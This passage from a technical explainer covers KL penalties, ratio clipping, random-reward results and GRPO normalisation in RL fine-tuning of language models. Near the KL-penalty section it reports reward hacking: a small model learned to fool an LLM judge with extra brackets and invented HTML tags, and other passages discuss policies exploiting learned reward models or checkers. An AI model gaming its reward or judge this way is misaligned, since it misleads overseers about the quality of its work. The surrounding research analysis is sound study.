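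E[r] = Σ π · (π_ref/π) = Σ π_ref = 1.

Both estimators therefore have the right average.

K1 is noisy. *Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* points out that it can even be negative, although the divergence never is. K3, which comes from Schulman's (2020) blog post *Approximating KL Divergence*, is never negative and is much less noisy when the policy is close to the reference. Suppose the policy gives two possible tokens probabilities of 55% and 45%, while the reference gives them 50% each. The divergence is 0.005, and a single K1 estimate has a standard deviation of 0.1, compared with 0.0007 for K3. This advantage disappears when the policy is far from the reference. If the policy gives the tokens 90% and 10%, both standard deviations are about 0.67.

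According to *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), InstructGPT used the K1 estimator, while DeepSeekMath, which introduced GRPO, used K3. DeepSeekMath also moved the penalty from the reward to the loss, a change that matters more than the estimator's noise.

### A gradient with two terms

Let k be any estimator of the divergence. Its average is Σ π · k, and the product rule gives

∇E[k] = Σ k · ∇π + Σ π · ∇k = E[k · ∇log π] + E[∇k].

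The first term arises because changing the weights changes how often the policy samples each token, and the second because it also changes the value of k for a given token.

A program that subtracts k from the reward treats it as a plain number and produces only the first term. If the program instead adds k to the loss and differentiates it, it produces only the second term. This is because automatic differentiation follows the arithmetic from the weights to the loss, which treats the sampled tokens as fixed and so leaves out the effect of the weights on which tokens are sampled.

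For K1, the second term is E[∇log π], which is zero. The first term is therefore the whole gradient, so K1 gives the correct expected gradient when it is placed in the reward but an expected gradient of zero when it is placed in the loss. For K3, neither term is zero. Its second term is the average of (1 − r) · ∇log π, which equals the gradient of KL(π_ref ‖ π), the divergence with the two policies swapped. Most papers call this the forward KL and the intended penalty the reverse KL.

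A one-token example with two options, A and B, illustrates all four placements. The policy gives A a probability of 0.9, and the reference gives it 0.5. Raising A's logit changes log π(A) at a rate of 0.1 and log π(B) at a rate of −0.9.

| | Option A | Option B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | 0.59 | −1.61 | 0.37 |
| K3 | 0.14 | 2.39 | 0.37 |

The average gradients with respect to A's logit are:

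| Placement | Calculation | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward (the true gradient) | 0.9 × 0.59 × 0.1 + 0.1 × (−1.61) × (−0.9) | +0.198 |
| K1 in the loss | 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × (−0.9) | 0 |
| K3 in the loss | 0.9 × 0.44 × 0.1 + 0.1 × (−4) × (−0.9) | +0.4 |
| K3 in the reward | 0.9 × 0.14 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 2.39 × (−0.9) | −0.202 |

Training moves against the gradient of a penalty, so a positive gradient moves A's probability back from 0.9 towards 0.5. Putting K3 in the reward instead raises that probability further. The policy produces B too rarely, so K1 gives B a bonus of 1.61. K3 is never negative, which is useful for measuring the KL but harmful in the reward, because K3 can't give B a bonus. It penalizes B by 2.39 for being far from its reference probability, so training makes B even rarer.

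Putting K3 in both places restores the true gradient, since 0.4 − 0.202 = 0.198.

Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, analysed the loss placements and listed Hugging Face's training library and GRPO's published pseudocode among the work affected. They regard the penalty that K3 produces in the loss as an accident, because its strength is set by the term r − 1, which was added to reduce noise. Multiplying that term by any number λ leaves the estimator's average correct, but makes its gradient in the loss λ times that of the forward KL. In the example, λ = 2 gives +0.8 and λ = 0 gives 0.

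They also point to an estimator with the opposite property, half the squared log-ratio, known as K2. Its value is biased, averaging 0.28 in the example instead of 0.37, but its derivative is log(π/π_ref) · ∇log π, so using it in the loss gives exactly the correct gradient, +0.198.

### From one token to a whole response

An early token affects how far the policy later diverges from the reference policy. Suppose both policies give first words A and B a probability of 50% each. Later tokens add a KL divergence of 2 after A and none after B. The true gradient of the total divergence with respect to A's logit is 0.5 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.5, so minimizing the divergence makes A less likely. A penalty in the loss that treats each token separately gives zero gradient for the first word, because the policies agree there.

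K1 in the reward avoids this problem if each token's update includes the penalties on later tokens, as it does in PPO. K2 applied token by token in the loss does not avoid it.

This also means that K3 in the loss can be described as a forward KL only at each token. A forward KL between whole responses would average over text sampled from the reference policy, but training uses text sampled from the current policy. No single objective is known for the whole response, and Tang and Munos conclude that the update isn't even part of the gradient of any known divergence between whole responses.

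### What happened in training

Tang and Munos first tested the estimators on a toy problem with 100 options, where using K3 in the loss led to the optimum of the forward-KL objective instead of the intended one. They then ran RLVR on competition mathematics with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Using K3 in the loss and using the correct gradient gave similar rewards at similar divergences, while using K1 in the loss produced the most divergence for the same reward.

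The first two did not differ, as one would expect for a policy near its reference. When the policy gives option A 55% instead of 90%, the true gradient is 0.0497 and the forward-KL gradient is 0.05. To test a larger gap, Tang and Munos trained an 8B model to imitate a 70B model by minimising the KL divergence without a reward. K3 in the loss made little progress, the correct token-by-token gradient did better, and the correct whole-response gradient did best.

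The broadest comparison is *A Comedy of Estimators*, in which Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues tested all four placements in RLVR. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset, with fresh samples for every update and β set to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 or 1.

K3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse on both models at every β. The gradient of K1 in the loss averages zero, so it should in theory have matched training without a penalty. But the gradient is not zero on each sample, and the noise this adds grows with β. Llama became unstable at every β except 0.1. Qwen was stable at 0.05 and unstable at 1, and the paper's text and figure caption are inconsistent about the values in between.

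The other two placements trained stably, and K1 in the reward produced the better models. On Qwen at β = 0.05, its relative accuracy gains over K3 in the loss were 6.2% on mathematics and 19.1% on college physics, chemistry and biology. On Llama, the gains were 15.9% on mathematics and 3.7% on the sciences. Because the gain was larger on the sciences only for Qwen, the results don't show that an unbiased gradient helps especially with unfamiliar subjects.

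A further experiment gives stronger evidence that the gain comes from removing the bias. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen with K1 or K3 in both the reward and the loss, which makes the gradient unbiased for either estimator. Both versions beat K3 in the loss alone, and K3 in both places scored highest on the science questions, so the K3 formula itself is not the problem.

However, all these comparisons hold β fixed, and the same β can give penalties of different strengths. In the two-option example, K3 in the loss produces a gradient twice as large as the true one. Shah and colleagues found that a larger β lowered accuracy for both stable placements, so K3 in the loss may have done worse partly because it restrained the policy more. Comparing the methods at equal divergence would settle this. Tang and Munos made such a comparison and found little difference, but they measured reward during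 training, not accuracy on other tasks.

Shah and colleagues also tested asynchronous training, in which the program generates responses while the policy is being updated, so the samples come from an older version of the policy. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, at asynchrony levels of 5, 10 and 20, with β = 0.005. None of the four placements is unbiased in this setting. Training was still stable with K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss, but not with the other two placements or without a penalty. In asynchronous training of Qwen2.5-7B on MATH, K1 in the reward beat K3 in the loss on every evaluation. The penalty can therefore help when samples are stale, even in RLVR, where many developers omit it.

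### Correcting for stale samples

When the samples come from an older policy, π_old, assumption 4 fails and neither K1 nor K3 has the right average. According to PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, the average of K3 on such tokens is still a non-negative measure of difference, but it doesn't estimate either KL divergence.

GRPO multiplies each advantage by the probability ratio ρ = π/π_old but leaves the KL term unweighted. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) identified this omission and proposed multiplying K3 by ρ as well. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek's report on a later model, adopts the same correction.

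The correction does more than reweight old samples. Because ρ depends on the current weights, automatic differentiation now also produces the missing first term:

∇(ρ · K3) = ρ · (K3 + 1 − r) · ∇log π = ρ · log(π/π_ref) · ∇log π.

The r in K3 cancels, leaving the update that K1 would give as a reward for that token. This holds even on the first step, when ρ is exactly 1. In the two-option example, omitting ρ because it equals 1 changes the gradient from +0.198 to +0.4.

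The effect is largest for tokens whose probability under the policy has fallen close to zero. If the reference gives a token 50% and the policy now gives it 0.1%, r is 500. Plain K3 in the loss multiplies ∇log π by −499, and the corrected version multiplies it by −6.2ρ. If the token had a probability of 10% when it was sampled, ρ is 0.01, and the two contributions, weighted by that 10%, have average sizes of about 50 and 0.006. DeepSeek's report attributes noisy updates, which accumulate and make training unstable, to these unbounded weights. The report does not include an ablation of the correction, and the correction still ignores the effect of each token on later ones.

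Zhang and colleagues reported that, in RLVR with Qwen3-4B, the best of their corrected methods scored 52% on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 47% for *DAPO*. But they also changed the clipping and updated the reference policy during training, so it is unclear how much the corrected penalty contributed.

### Is the forward KL a reasonable penalty?

Using K3 in the loss violates assumption 5, but training is usually still stable. For freshly sampled tokens, K3's average gradient with respect to a token's logit is π − π_ref, the same as in supervised training on the reference policy's next tokens. This gradient never exceeds 1 in size, and a gradient descent step always pushes the policy back towards the reference.

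The forward-KL gradient is better behaved than the true gradient in one respect, because the true gradient fades as the policy becomes certain. If the policy gives option A 99.9% and the reference gives it 50%, the true gradient is only 0.007, while the forward-KL gradient is 0.499. The forward KL therefore still strongly corrects a policy that has nearly lost an option. But almost all of this gradient comes from one sample in a thousand with a very large weight, so a small batch will often miss it.

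The stability also depends on treating tokens separately. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) applies the estimators to whole responses, for language models that refine many tokens at once instead of writing from left to right. K3 in the loss was unstable there, while K2 was stable. This fits the formula, because r for a whole response is the product of the per-token ratios. If each of 200 tokens is 5% more likely under the reference than under the policy, r is about 17,000.

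For a single choice, the forward-KL objective has an exact optimum, which Tang and Munos give as

π(y) = β · π_ref(y) / (λ − R(y)),

where the constant λ (unrelated to the multiplier above) makes the probabilities sum to one. In the earlier example with rewards of 1 and 0 and β = 0.5, this policy gives the better response 81% of the time, compared with 88% under the intended objective. The difference is much larger at small β. With β = 0.05, the intended optimum gives the worse response about twice in a billion attempts, and the forward-KL optimum gives it 2.4% of the time.

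A developer might want that, because in RLVR a policy that keeps several ways of solving a problem may go on to discover better ones. *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) studies the forward KL as an objective in its own right, so at least some researchers would choose this penalty deliberately. Zhang and colleagues trained with both directions, using a recent version of the policy as the reference, and neither direction had a consistent lead. In one pair of runs, the policy trained with the forward KL ended at 59% on the 2024 AIME and 48% on the 2025 AIME, while the one trained with the reverse KL ended at 57% and 51%.

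With a learned reward model, the forward KL has a serious weakness, because it barely penalizes the policy for writing responses that the reference almost never would. Suppose the reference policy produces a faulty response once in a trillion times, and the reward model overrates it by 20β while every other response has reward zero. The intended optimum gives the faulty response about 0.05% of the time. The forward-KL optimum gives it 95% of the time, and would do so however rare the response was under the reference. Training might never find such a response, but the penalty would do little to stop a policy that had found it from producing it often. Since the KL penalty in RLHF is meant to keep the policy where the reward model is reliable, the intended direction is easier to defend when the reward model is learned. The comparisons of placements by Shah and colleagues and by Tang and Munos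 did not use a learned reward model, so they do not test this weakness.

### Fixed and adaptive β

A fixed β sets the weight of the KL penalty, but how far the policy moves depends on the run. If training follows the exact gradient from the reference policy, the penalised objective never falls, so β times the divergence can't exceed the rise in average reward. With rewards between 0 and 1, the divergence therefore stays below 1/β, which is 20 for β = 0.05 but 1,000 for β = 0.001. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) analyses this kind of limit and stresses that it bounds the size of the policy's change, not its direction. The policy can still move as far as the bound allows by exploiting the checker. The bound also requires the exact gradient, so it doesn't cover K3 in the loss.

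The alternative is the adaptive β of OpenAI's 2019 system, which holds the divergence near a target and which Kwa and colleagues describe as common. After each batch, that system computed

error = clip((KL − target)/target, −0.2, 0.2)

and multiplied β by 1 + 0.1 · error. Multiplying all rewards by ten therefore eventually raises β tenfold and leaves the balance between reward and penalty unchanged.

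An adaptive β works only if a higher β lowers the divergence, which depends on where the penalty enters the update. With K1 in the loss, a higher β only adds noise. If the divergence stays well above the target, β grows a thousandfold in 350 updates. With K3 in the reward, a higher β can push the policy further away, which raises β again. Training can therefore become unstable when a program penalises the divergence incorrectly, even if it logs the divergence correctly. Neither a fixed nor an adaptive β helps when reward errors have heavy tails.

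### Moving the reference, or dropping the penalty

Some developers let the policy move further from its starting point by replacing the reference during training. For one 32-billion-parameter model, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used β = 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps. Zhang and colleagues replace the reference at regular intervals or whenever the average divergence exceeds a target.

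In theory, resetting the reference policy only weakens the penalty. If training reaches the optimum π_ref · exp(R/β)/Z and then starts again with that policy as the reference, the next optimum is proportional to π_ref · exp(2R/β). After i rounds, the result matches a single run with β/i. In the example with β = 0.5, the second round raises the probability of the better response from 88% to 98%.

In practice, resets and a lower β had different effects. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained models to summarise Reddit posts using a learned reward model. A larger reward model supplied the preference data and judged the results. For a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, resets raised the win rate against reference summaries from 62.2% to 78.1%, and no fixed β matched this. Two other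 models gained 8 and 16 points, and a fourth, already at 82.5%, did not improve. They argue that long training between resets brings the policy to regions where small changes in its weights hardly affect the reward, and where the reward model is more accurate. They observed that the reward model's error fell along with the size of the gradient late in each round. These results do not contradict the theoretical equivalence, which assumes that every round reaches its optimum and does not account for the path the policy takes to get there.

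Other developers drop the penalty, which saves the memory and computation needed for the reference policy. Ackermann and colleagues write that the GLM-4.5 and Olmo teams recently did this, while the Kimi team kept the penalty for stability. According to DeepSeek's V3.2 report, the best strength varies by domain, and mathematics can benefit from a weak penalty or none. Shah and colleagues used RLVR to train models to predict the inputs and outputs of code, and got their best results without a penalty.

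Whether this is safe depends on the reward. Ackermann and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 models with three kinds of reward, and also tried replacing the KL penalty with a penalty on the squared size of the gradient. The first four rows of the table give accuracy on school mathematics, and the last three give win rates against reference responses in chat:

| Reward | Model size | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
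|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 0.5B | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Rule-based checker | 1.5B | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Language model as judge | 0.5B | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Language model as judge | 1.5B | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| Learned reward model | 0.5B | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| Learned reward model | 1.5B | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Learned reward model | 3B | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |

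With a rule-based checker, the KL penalty made no difference or hurt performance. With a learned reward model, it helped at every model size, even though all the chat runs used early stopping, which limits the damage from exploiting the reward. With a language model as judge, the 1.5B model's score fell from 37.5% to 1.9% after training without the penalty. In a similar run, the 0.5B model learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and made-up HTML tags, even though the judge was given the correct answer.

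The gradient penalty did best in every row without any reference policy, so staying near the starting model isn't the only way to limit reward hacking. Its theoretical justification assumes that similar responses deserve similar rewards, which is doubtful for mathematics, where changing one digit can make a correct answer wrong. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that the penalty could steer the policy into a region where the reward is stable but wrong.

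## Clipping the probability ratio, and the gains from random rewards

The KL penalty limits how far the policy drifts from the reference over a whole run. PPO's clip is meant to limit how far the policy moves while training reuses one batch of samples. It therefore bears on assumption 6 (each update is small) and assumption 5 (the average update is the gradient of the stated objective). Some models improve at mathematics even when a coin flip decides their rewards, and researchers have disagreed since 2025 about whether clipping is the reason.

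### What the clip does

For each token, PPO multiplies the advantage by the probability ratio and by the clipped ratio, and maximises the smaller product. With the usual ε of 0.2, the gradient has these effects:

| | Ratio below 0.8 | Ratio from 0.8 to 1.2 | Ratio above 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive advantage | Makes the token likelier | Makes the token likelier | None |
| Negative advantage | None | Makes the token less likely | Makes the token less likely |

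When the advantage is 1 and the ratio is 1.5, PPO uses the smaller of 1.5 and the clipped value 1.2. The result, 1.2, is a constant, so it has no gradient. At a ratio of 0.5, PPO uses 0.5 rather than 0.8. That value still depends on the weights, so a good token that has become less likely by accident can recover. When the advantage is −1, PPO uses the constant −0.8 rather than −0.5 at a ratio of 0.5, so there is again no gradient. At a ratio of 1.5, it uses −1.5 rather than −1.2, which still has a gradient.

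The clip thus removes the incentive to change a token's probability further once it has moved far enough in the intended direction, but it does not keep the ratio within the limit. All tokens share the same weights, so updates from other tokens can carry a token past the limit. Adam's momentum can do the same, because with a decay rate of 0.9, about 90% of a gradient's contribution comes in later updates. The clip also does not restrict the size of the step that crosses the limit, which is how a ratio of 1.81 could occur in the PyTorch reproduction of OpenAI's 2019 system. Finally, the limit applies to each token separately, not to the whole response. If each of 1,000 tokens becomes 1% more likely, every ratio stays well below 1.2, but the response becomes about 21,000 times as likely.

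Clipping therefore doesn't guarantee assumption 6, and it violates assumption 5 whenever it acts, because the tokens it drops would have contributed to the true gradient. (Truncated importance weights, a different device, keep a token's gradient but cap its size.)

### Likely tokens have more room

The limits are proportional to a token's old probability, so unlikely tokens reach them after smaller absolute changes. A token with an old probability of 0.02 reaches the upper limit at 0.024, after a rise of only 0.004. A token above 0.833 can never reach it, because the limit is greater than 1. For a token at 0.85, for example, the limit is 1.02.

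*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) analyses the effect of clipping when rewards are random. Advantages are then positive or negative regardless of the token, and without clipping their effects cancel on average. With clipping, they still cancel while the ratio is between 0.8 and 1.2. Above 1.2, only negative advantages have a gradient, and below 0.8 only positive ones do, so the average update pushes the ratio back towards the range. If a token had a probability of 0.85 under the old policy, its ratio can't exceed 1.2, because its new probability would have to be above 1. Clipping can therefore only push that token's probability up. The paper concludes that clipping favours whatever the model already tends to do.

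This argument is about one token at a time, but the probabilities of all tokens must sum to one. Suppose there are two options, A at 85% and B at 15%, and the clipping range for B is 12% to 18%. If A rises above 88%, B falls below its lower limit, and clipping pushes B back up and A back down. The lack of an upper limit on A is therefore not much of an advantage.

Clipping still favours the likelier option on average, but this asymmetry is smaller and arises only after the policy has moved far enough to leave the clipping range. Suppose random updates have moved the log-odds of A up or down by 0.4, so that A is at 89.4% or 79.2%. The average push on the log-odds is proportional to the product of the two options' probabilities, so the downward push at 89.4% (0.095) is weaker than the upward push at 79.2% (0.165).

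### What coin-flip rewards did

Shao and colleagues tested random rewards in RLVR by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model, with GRPO and no KL penalty. Its accuracy on MATH-500 started at 49.4%. It rose by 29.1 points with correct rewards, by 21.4 points when a randomly chosen half of all responses received a reward of 1, and by 24.1 points when only selected wrong answers were rewarded. Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed flat or got worse under the random and wrong-answer rewards.

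The share of rewarded responses hardly affected the eventual gain, which was 15 to 20 points whether each response was rewarded with probability 0.7, 0.3 or 0.001. At 0.001, only about one prompt in a batch of 64 has a reward for any of its 16 responses, so nearly all prompts contribute nothing to the update.

The gain came partly from the model writing Python code more often. Before training, 65% of its answers already contained code, although it could not run the code. It solved 60.9% of problems when it wrote code and 28.0% when it didn't. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, that change alone would have raised overall accuracy to about 59%, accounting for nearly half of the gain. The Llama and OLMo models either wrote no code or were less accurate when they did, so they would not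 have benefited in the same way.

Changing the prompt produced much of the improvement without any training. When Shao and colleagues made the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python", its accuracy rose to 64.4%. A prompt of meaningless Latin placeholder text raised it to 68.8%, two points below its accuracy after training with coin-flip rewards. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that RL gains should at least exceed what the untrained model achieves with a better prompt. By that standard, the random rewards achieved very little.

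### Does clipping cause the gain?

Shao and colleagues tested their explanation by removing clipping in three ways. They deleted it from the loss, enlarged the minibatch so that each batch of samples gave only one update and there was nothing to clip, or reduced the number of samples, which had the same effect. Runs with clipping improved reliably, but none of these versions did. The average probability of the sampled tokens rose with clipping and stayed roughly constant without it.

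The two versions with one update per batch are weak evidence because they made only an eighth as many updates. A random walk with an eighth as many steps of the same size typically gets about a third as far, so these runs would have drifted less regardless of clipping's effect. Removing the clip from the loss is the fairer test. Runs without it varied widely between random seeds, and some reached high accuracy. In 2025 Shao and colleagues called clipping a hypothesis and left the exact mechanism to future work, but the 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* presents it as the explanation.

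In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with the same model, training data and main settings, and got a different result. Several unclipped runs improved, while some clipped runs declined. Clipping acted on about 0.1% of tokens and never on more than 0.2%. Lowering ε to 0.15 or 0.1 made little difference. Some runs failed, and the successful ones ended near 70% regardless of ε.

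They did find that entropy, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability, fell with clipping and rose without it. Their theory predicts that unclipped random updates raise the entropy of a two-option policy if the more likely option has a probability above about 82%, and lower it if the options are more balanced. They estimated the corresponding quantity for the real model on 500 questions, and for 358 of them it was in the range where the theory predicts that entropy rises.

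Training without the clip became unstable for another model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. Its accuracy rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 unclipped steps on random rewards, but around step 150 its gradients exploded and its accuracy collapsed. With clipping, the model improved without collapsing. Chen and colleagues conclude that clipping stabilises training but provides no useful learning signal.

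They also support this conclusion with a bound. For their settings, the unclipped objective is on average at least 17 times as large as the correction that upper clipping makes to it. The arithmetic is correct, but the bound relies on an assumption that does not fit their own data. It assumes that an update multiplies a token's probability by at most e^(η/p), where p is the old probability and η is the learning rate, 5 × 10⁻⁷. Under this rule, a ratio can exceed 1.2 only if p is below about 3 in a million. Yet clipping occurred on about one sampled token in a thousand, and it is implausible that so many were that rare. In a real network, the learning rate applies to billions of weights, and many tiny changes can together change a token's probability by much more than the rule allows.

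The bound also compares absolute sizes, not average directions. Under random rewards, the large unclipped part averages zero, so a small correction could still have a larger total effect if it always pointed the same way. Random steps accumulate only with the square root of their number, so if the random part of each update were 17 times as large as a steady correction, their totals would be about equal after 17² ≈ 290 updates. A run of 300 steps with eight updates each has 2,400 updates. Nobody has shown that the correction is that steady, but the bound can't rule it out. The unclipped runs that improved are better evidence against the clipping explanation.

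Oertell, Zhan and colleagues raised a different objection in a 2025 note. If rewards are coin flips, every policy has the same expected reward, so the true gradient is zero and a sound algorithm should leave performance unchanged on average. They trained Qwen2.5-Math models with RLOO, which uses the mean reward of the other responses as a baseline, and with REBEL, which fits the policy to reward differences by regression. Accuracy stayed flat with both under random rewards and improved under correct ones. PPO and GRPO changed accuracy considerably under random rewards, and GRPO raised it with one random seed and lowered it with another.

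They also tried a problem with two equally good options and no language model. GRPO drifted towards the option that was more likely at the start and plain policy gradient did not, which agrees with the two-option calculation above. The language-model result fits the clipping explanation less well, because a bias towards a useful habit should raise accuracy with most seeds. According to Chen and colleagues, the runs also used a fifth of Shao and colleagues' learning rate and cut responses off at 1,024 tokens, so the two sets of results are hard to compare.

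An unbiased gradient keeps the average accuracy across runs approximately flat, but single runs can still drift. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained an OLMo-2 checkpoint 16 times with random rewards on responses from an earlier checkpoint. Its accuracy on arithmetic problems started at 13.5%, and the best run reached 80%. But the mean gain was 4.5 points, which implies that the other 15 runs gained only about 0.4 points on average. One or two runs would probably have shown almost no gain, and reporting only the best run would have greatly overstated the effect.

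### Memorised problems and stronger models

Another explanation is contamination, the presence of test problems in the training data. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. From that alone, the model completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and answered 53.6% correctly. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench problems released in 2025, Qwen's completion rate was zero.

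Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic expressions with 5 or 10 steps that no model could have memorised. On these, correct rewards improved Qwen steadily, random rewards produced no reliable gain, and reversed rewards made performance collapse. Shao and colleagues' data are consistent with this. Random rewards added about 10 points on the 2024 AIME competition, but most such gains vanished on the 2025 problems, which are newer than the model.

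This explanation is at least partly compatible with the clipping explanation, because Wu and colleagues accept the clipping bias and use it to explain how random rewards bring out memorised answers. The tokens of a memorised solution are already very likely, so the upper limit doesn't restrict them. In the 10-step calculations, a typical token has a probability of about 0.5, and the clip tends to keep it between 0.4 and 0.6.

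However, the new problems are also of a different type from those in MATH-500. They are long decimal calculations, and the checker gives partial credit based on how close the answer is to the correct value. Habits that help with competition problems may not help with these calculations. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for memorisation inside the network and identifies layers that appear to switch the model from reasoning to recall. But it treats every question whose answer changes from wrong to right during training as leaked, so it assumes contamination instead of testing for it.

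Chen and colleagues attribute the gains to the model's strength. The distilled Llama improved under random rewards, and so did QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, when they trained it on hard competition problems. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not achieve similar gains, although it may have been contaminated. These results are mixed evidence against contamination, because the paper calls the Llama family uncontaminated in one place but reports in another that the distilled model's base and teacher had both seen MATH-500 material. *Mirage or Method?* reaches a related conclusion and links such surprising results to how often the model can already solve the task in several attempts.

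The theory of model strength may explain why strong models fluctuate less, but it does not explain why they should improve. It measures how much of the advantage that correct responses should receive is lost when rewards are random. For a group of 16 responses with 12 correct, the correct ones should receive a total of 3 (before division by the standard deviation), and the expected loss is also 3. The two are equal for every number of correct responses, so on average random rewards give correct responses no advantage.

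Mao and colleagues tested both explanations. They trained two OLMo-2 checkpoints, one from the end of pretraining and one from slightly later, on the same responses with the same random rewards. With one set of responses, the later checkpoint gained 4.5 points and the earlier one 0.6. With the other set, they gained 13.7 and 2.9. The number of wrong answers rewarded by chance was the same for both checkpoints, so it can't explain the difference. The test problems were synthetic, so memorised benchmark answers can't fully explain the gains either.

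Another experiment replaced the training questions with random tokens. When the prompt kept its instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When the whole prompt was random, no evaluation exceeded 23%. The model evidently needed a cue to produce mathematical reasoning, but not an actual problem. This fits the view that random rewards can strengthen a useful way of answering that the model already has, whatever the mechanism.

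In *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, Gupta and Joshi (2026) consider the mechanism unresolved because the experiments differ in prompts, clipping and models. Accounts of the prompts also conflict. Chen and colleagues write that Shao and colleagues left out Qwen's instruction to put the final answer in a box, but the 2025 version of *Spurious Rewards* reports using Qwen's default prompt, which includes that instruction.

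It is fairly well established that random rewards can raise a benchmark score by a large amount without teaching the model any new mathematics, and that clipping tends to concentrate the policy on outputs it already produces often. In clipped runs, one group found that token probabilities rose and the other found that entropy fell. It is still unclear whether this concentration causes the gains. It isn't necessary for them, because accuracy and entropy rose together in Chen and colleagues' unclipped runs. A better test would compare clipped and unclipped training over many seeds, with the same prompt and number of updates, on problems written after the model's release.

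### Clipping with a learned reward

Shao et al., Chen et al. and Wu et al. all replaced an automatic checker's reward in their experiments, and the first two used no KL penalty. With a penalty and coin-flip rewards, the only optimum would be the reference policy, because every policy has the same expected reward and the objective is therefore a constant minus β times the KL divergence. In ordinary RLHF, the penalty would therefore counteract both random drift in the policy and any bias from clipping. The bias could still matter when a reward model can barely distinguish between responses to a prompt, because the advantages are then mostly noise.

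RLHF may not need clipping. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian et al., 2024) found that RLOO and other simple methods in the style of REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient, outperformed PPO in RLHF. These methods also omit PPO's value model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of clipping. Still, the result is consistent with how clipping works. A program that makes one update per batch, as Hugging Face's GRPO trainer does by default, has nothing to clip unless its samples are stale for some other reason.

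Clipping seems more useful when a program makes several updates using noisy rewards. Gupta and Joshi describe one study that randomly flipped rewards and trained with a KL penalty but without clipping. Restoring clipping raised accuracy by about 6 points in a short ablation, so its absence may have caused part of the damage blamed on noisy rewards.

*DAPO*, a modified version of GRPO, keeps the clip but raises its upper limit. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* quotes the reason: the probability of an unlikely "exploration" token is "too tightly bounded to be uplifted." Raising the limit from 1.2 to 1.28, for example, would let a token at 0.02 rise by 0.0056 instead of 0.004 before its gradient stops. The upper limit would also stop affecting tokens above 0.78, instead of only those above 0.83. However, the limit is still proportional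 to the old probability, so most of the asymmetry remains. The lower limit is unchanged, so bad tokens lose their gradient after the same proportional fall.

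## Dividing by the group's standard deviation

Clipping affects only tokens whose ratios have left the permitted range, but GRPO's division by the standard deviation of a group's rewards changes every update. Each prompt has its own divisor, so the division also changes how much different prompts count. (Normalising over the whole batch divides all prompts by the same number and leaves their relative weights alone.)

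### Rewards of 0 and 1

Suppose k of the G responses to a prompt are correct and receive a reward of 1, and the others receive 0. The rewards have a standard deviation of s = √(k(G − k))/G. With q = k/G for the share of correct responses, *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) shows that GRPO's advantages are

√((1 − q)/q) for a correct response, and −√(q/(1 − q)) for a wrong one.

For a group of eight this gives:

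| Correct responses | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong | Size of update | Size without division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 4 of 8 | 1 | −1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 | 0.11 |

Some programs compute the standard deviation with G − 1 instead of G, as *SPPO* (2026) does. This lowers the 2.65 to 2.47, but it shrinks all advantages by the same 6%, so it doesn't change the balance between prompts.

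The last two columns follow from an identity that Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. Let d_right be the average of ∇log π(y|x) over the correct responses and d_wrong the average over the wrong ones. The correct responses have a total advantage of k(1 − k/G)/s, and the wrong ones have the same total with a minus sign. Dividing by G and using s² = k(G − k)/G² gives

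average update = s · (d_right − d_wrong).

This is exact for any network and any group with both right and wrong responses, as long as the samples are fresh and there is no KL penalty. Without the division, the factor is s² instead of s. If d_right − d_wrong has a similar size on each prompt, evenly split groups produce the largest updates with or without the division, even though a rare success gets a large advantage. The division only reduces the ratio of their update size to that of groups with one success from 2.3 to 1.5.

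### The arcsine objective

In a very large group, the share of correct responses equals the policy's success rate p on that prompt, and s equals √(p(1 − p)). The average of (r − p) · ∇log π is the gradient of the success rate, ∇p, so GRPO's average update is

∇p / √(p(1 − p)).

Now take the function h(p) = 2 · arcsin(√p). Its derivative is

2 · 1/√(1 − p) · 1/(2√p) = 1/√(p(1 − p)),

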